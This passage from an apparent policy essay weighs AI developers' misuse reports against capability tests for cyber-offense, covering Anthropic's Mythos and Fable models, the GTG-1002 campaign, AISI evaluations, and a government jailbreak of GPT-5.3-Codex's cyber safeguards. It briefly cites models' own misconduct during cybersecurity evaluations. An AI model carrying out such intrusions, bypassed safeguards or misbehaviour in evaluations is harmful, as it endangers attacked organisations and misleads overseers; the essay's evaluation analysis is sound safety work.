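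These tests have limits too. ExploitGym's main comparison switched off some protections that real software would have. In Anthropic's own Firefox test, nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, though Mythos Preview still beat older models when Anthropic removed them. Outside testers found that the model could attack small company networks with weak security from start to finish, and it completed one simulated attack that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. But those networks had no active defences, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment.

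The evidence for restricting Mythos Preview was therefore strong on one skill but weaker on the ability to carry out whole operations. That still seems enough reason for caution, since an attacker could combine the model's exploits with their own skills.

Anthropic continued to judge its later models mainly by tests. It rated Claude Opus 4.8 substantially below Mythos Preview on cyber capabilities. In June 2026, it found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills like exploit development. It gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable than Mythos 5 in tests.

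Anthropic has changed one of its risk verdicts in response to incidents, though not its verdict on hacking ability. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents involved the models' own conduct, not hackers, but they show that Anthropic is willing to revise a reassuring verdict after an embarrassing event.

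### From weaker models to stronger ones

All the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos, so applying them to the stronger models requires extrapolation. The only misuse of Fable or Mythos that Anthropic described was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

Access probably explains much of the difference. SC Media reported that about 200 organisations had been able to use Mythos through Project Glasswing. Fable, the version on general sale, blocks many cybersecurity requests or sends them to Opus 4.8. A hacker who asked Fable for an exploit might therefore have received an answer from Opus. Whether that would count as misuse of Fable depends on how Anthropic records it.

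Guru and colleagues argue that misuse of today's public models is a guide to how attackers will use more capable ones. This is probably right about attackers' aims and working habits. GTG-20006 would still want drone technology if it had a better model, and it could connect that model to much of its existing scaffolding. Current misuse also indicates the minimum that attackers could do with a more capable model. If hackers can complete an intrusion with Opus, they should be able to complete it with a model that is better at the same tasks, unless its safeguards stop them.

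Misuse of a weaker model is a poor guide to how much more a stronger one could do. Anthropic had earlier found that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. An investigator who watched hackers fail at this with Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to expect Mythos Preview to be so much better at it.

Small improvements in reliability at each step can also greatly increase the chance that a whole operation succeeds. If an attack has *n* steps, and an agent completes each with probability *q* and can't retry, it finishes the attack with probability *q*^*n*. With ten steps, an agent that is 80% reliable at each one finishes about 11% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable finishes about 60% of the time. Real agents can retry, and real steps aren't independent, so the actual figures would differ. But a developer could use its logs to record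 which steps failed, then test a new model on those steps. That would give a better forecast than assuming that attackers will do the same things faster.

Anthropic has similarly had to rely on weaker models to check some of its safeguards. It uses threat intelligence to check whether its filters against chemical and biological weapons are working. For Mythos Preview, it said this intelligence would come from generally available models because so few people could use the new one.

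### Legislators, expert panels and security agencies

The GTG-1002 report had its most direct political effect in the United States. In late November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the company's group for testing dangerous capabilities (the Frontier Red Team), appeared at a hearing on 17 December.

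A committee can reasonably call a hearing over a report that nobody outside the company can fully verify, because it is seeking information, not ruling on what happened. It would need better evidence to write a law that depended on the 80–90% figure. Anthropic had already corrected its announcement the day after publishing it, changing the AI's request rate from thousands per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Anyone who copied the original figure into a briefing would have greatly exaggerated the speed of the attack.

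The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. It left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Threat reports are good evidence that attackers use AI, but they include little about what defenders gain from it, so they can do little to settle that question.

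Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, so it did not have to rely on a developer's account to judge the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement in simulated multi-stage attacks. But AISI also found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

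AISI's advice was to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, which The Decoder noted was conventional. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main adviser on computer security, also published joint guidance on how defenders can prepare for and use advanced AI. This advice would be worth following even if Anthropic had overstated every case in its threat reports.

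AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI needed only about ten hours of manual work to develop a jailbreak that bypassed the model's safeguards against harmful cyber requests, though not on every attempt. The American centre used the model to find new flaws in real software. Government testers can therefore check a developer's claims about its models and safeguards. To check the claims in a threat report, they would need access to the logs or to a victim's computers.

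### How much weight should misuse carry?

The main argument for using misuse reports in verdicts is that attackers do things testers don't think of or aren't allowed to do. They attack live networks, build unusual scaffolding, break a task into innocent-looking pieces and keep going for weeks. A developer that tests a model for a few days with its own tools can easily underestimate what a patient group will achieve with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their simulated networks are easier than real ones in some respects, but attackers can pick targets that are easier than the simulations.

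The most obvious argument against relying on these reports is that they come out late. Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case about two months after detecting it, and its September 2026 report included activity from as early as December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released only seven months after Sonnet 3.7, so a threat report can describe a model that the company has already replaced. The delay matters less inside the company, which knows about a case long before publishing it. But even a report published immediately can't inform the first decision to release a model, because nobody outside the company has used it yet.

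Selection is less of a problem for verdicts than it is for statistics, because a single well-documented intrusion is enough to establish a minimum.

The conflict of interest is harder to assess. A dramatic case can advertise a model's power, but it can also embarrass the company that sold it. Developers face a similar conflict when they run their own tests. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat those tests, as AISI did, but they can't repeat a real campaign such as GTG-1002's attacks on 30 organisations.

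These points suggest that a confirmed attack should be able to raise a capability verdict, but a lack of attacks, or a set of unimpressive ones, should hardly lower it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have been right to ignore its uneventful October 2025 cases when it judged GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic would have had to revise the Sonnet 4.5 system card to explain how its verdict fitted with GTG-1002.

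Developers could learn still more from serious cases by turning them into tests. Google DeepMind did something similar in 2025, when its researchers studied about 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat intelligence team, and designed 50 challenges around common attack patterns. A developer could go further and rebuild one intrusion in a laboratory, with similar network weaknesses and similar scaffolding around the model. It could then run the attack with the old model, the new model, and skilled people without AI. No threat report so far has included a comparison with that last group. The copy would not match the victim's network exactly, and the developer would have to keep the working details private, but a government institute could run the same test and publish the scores.
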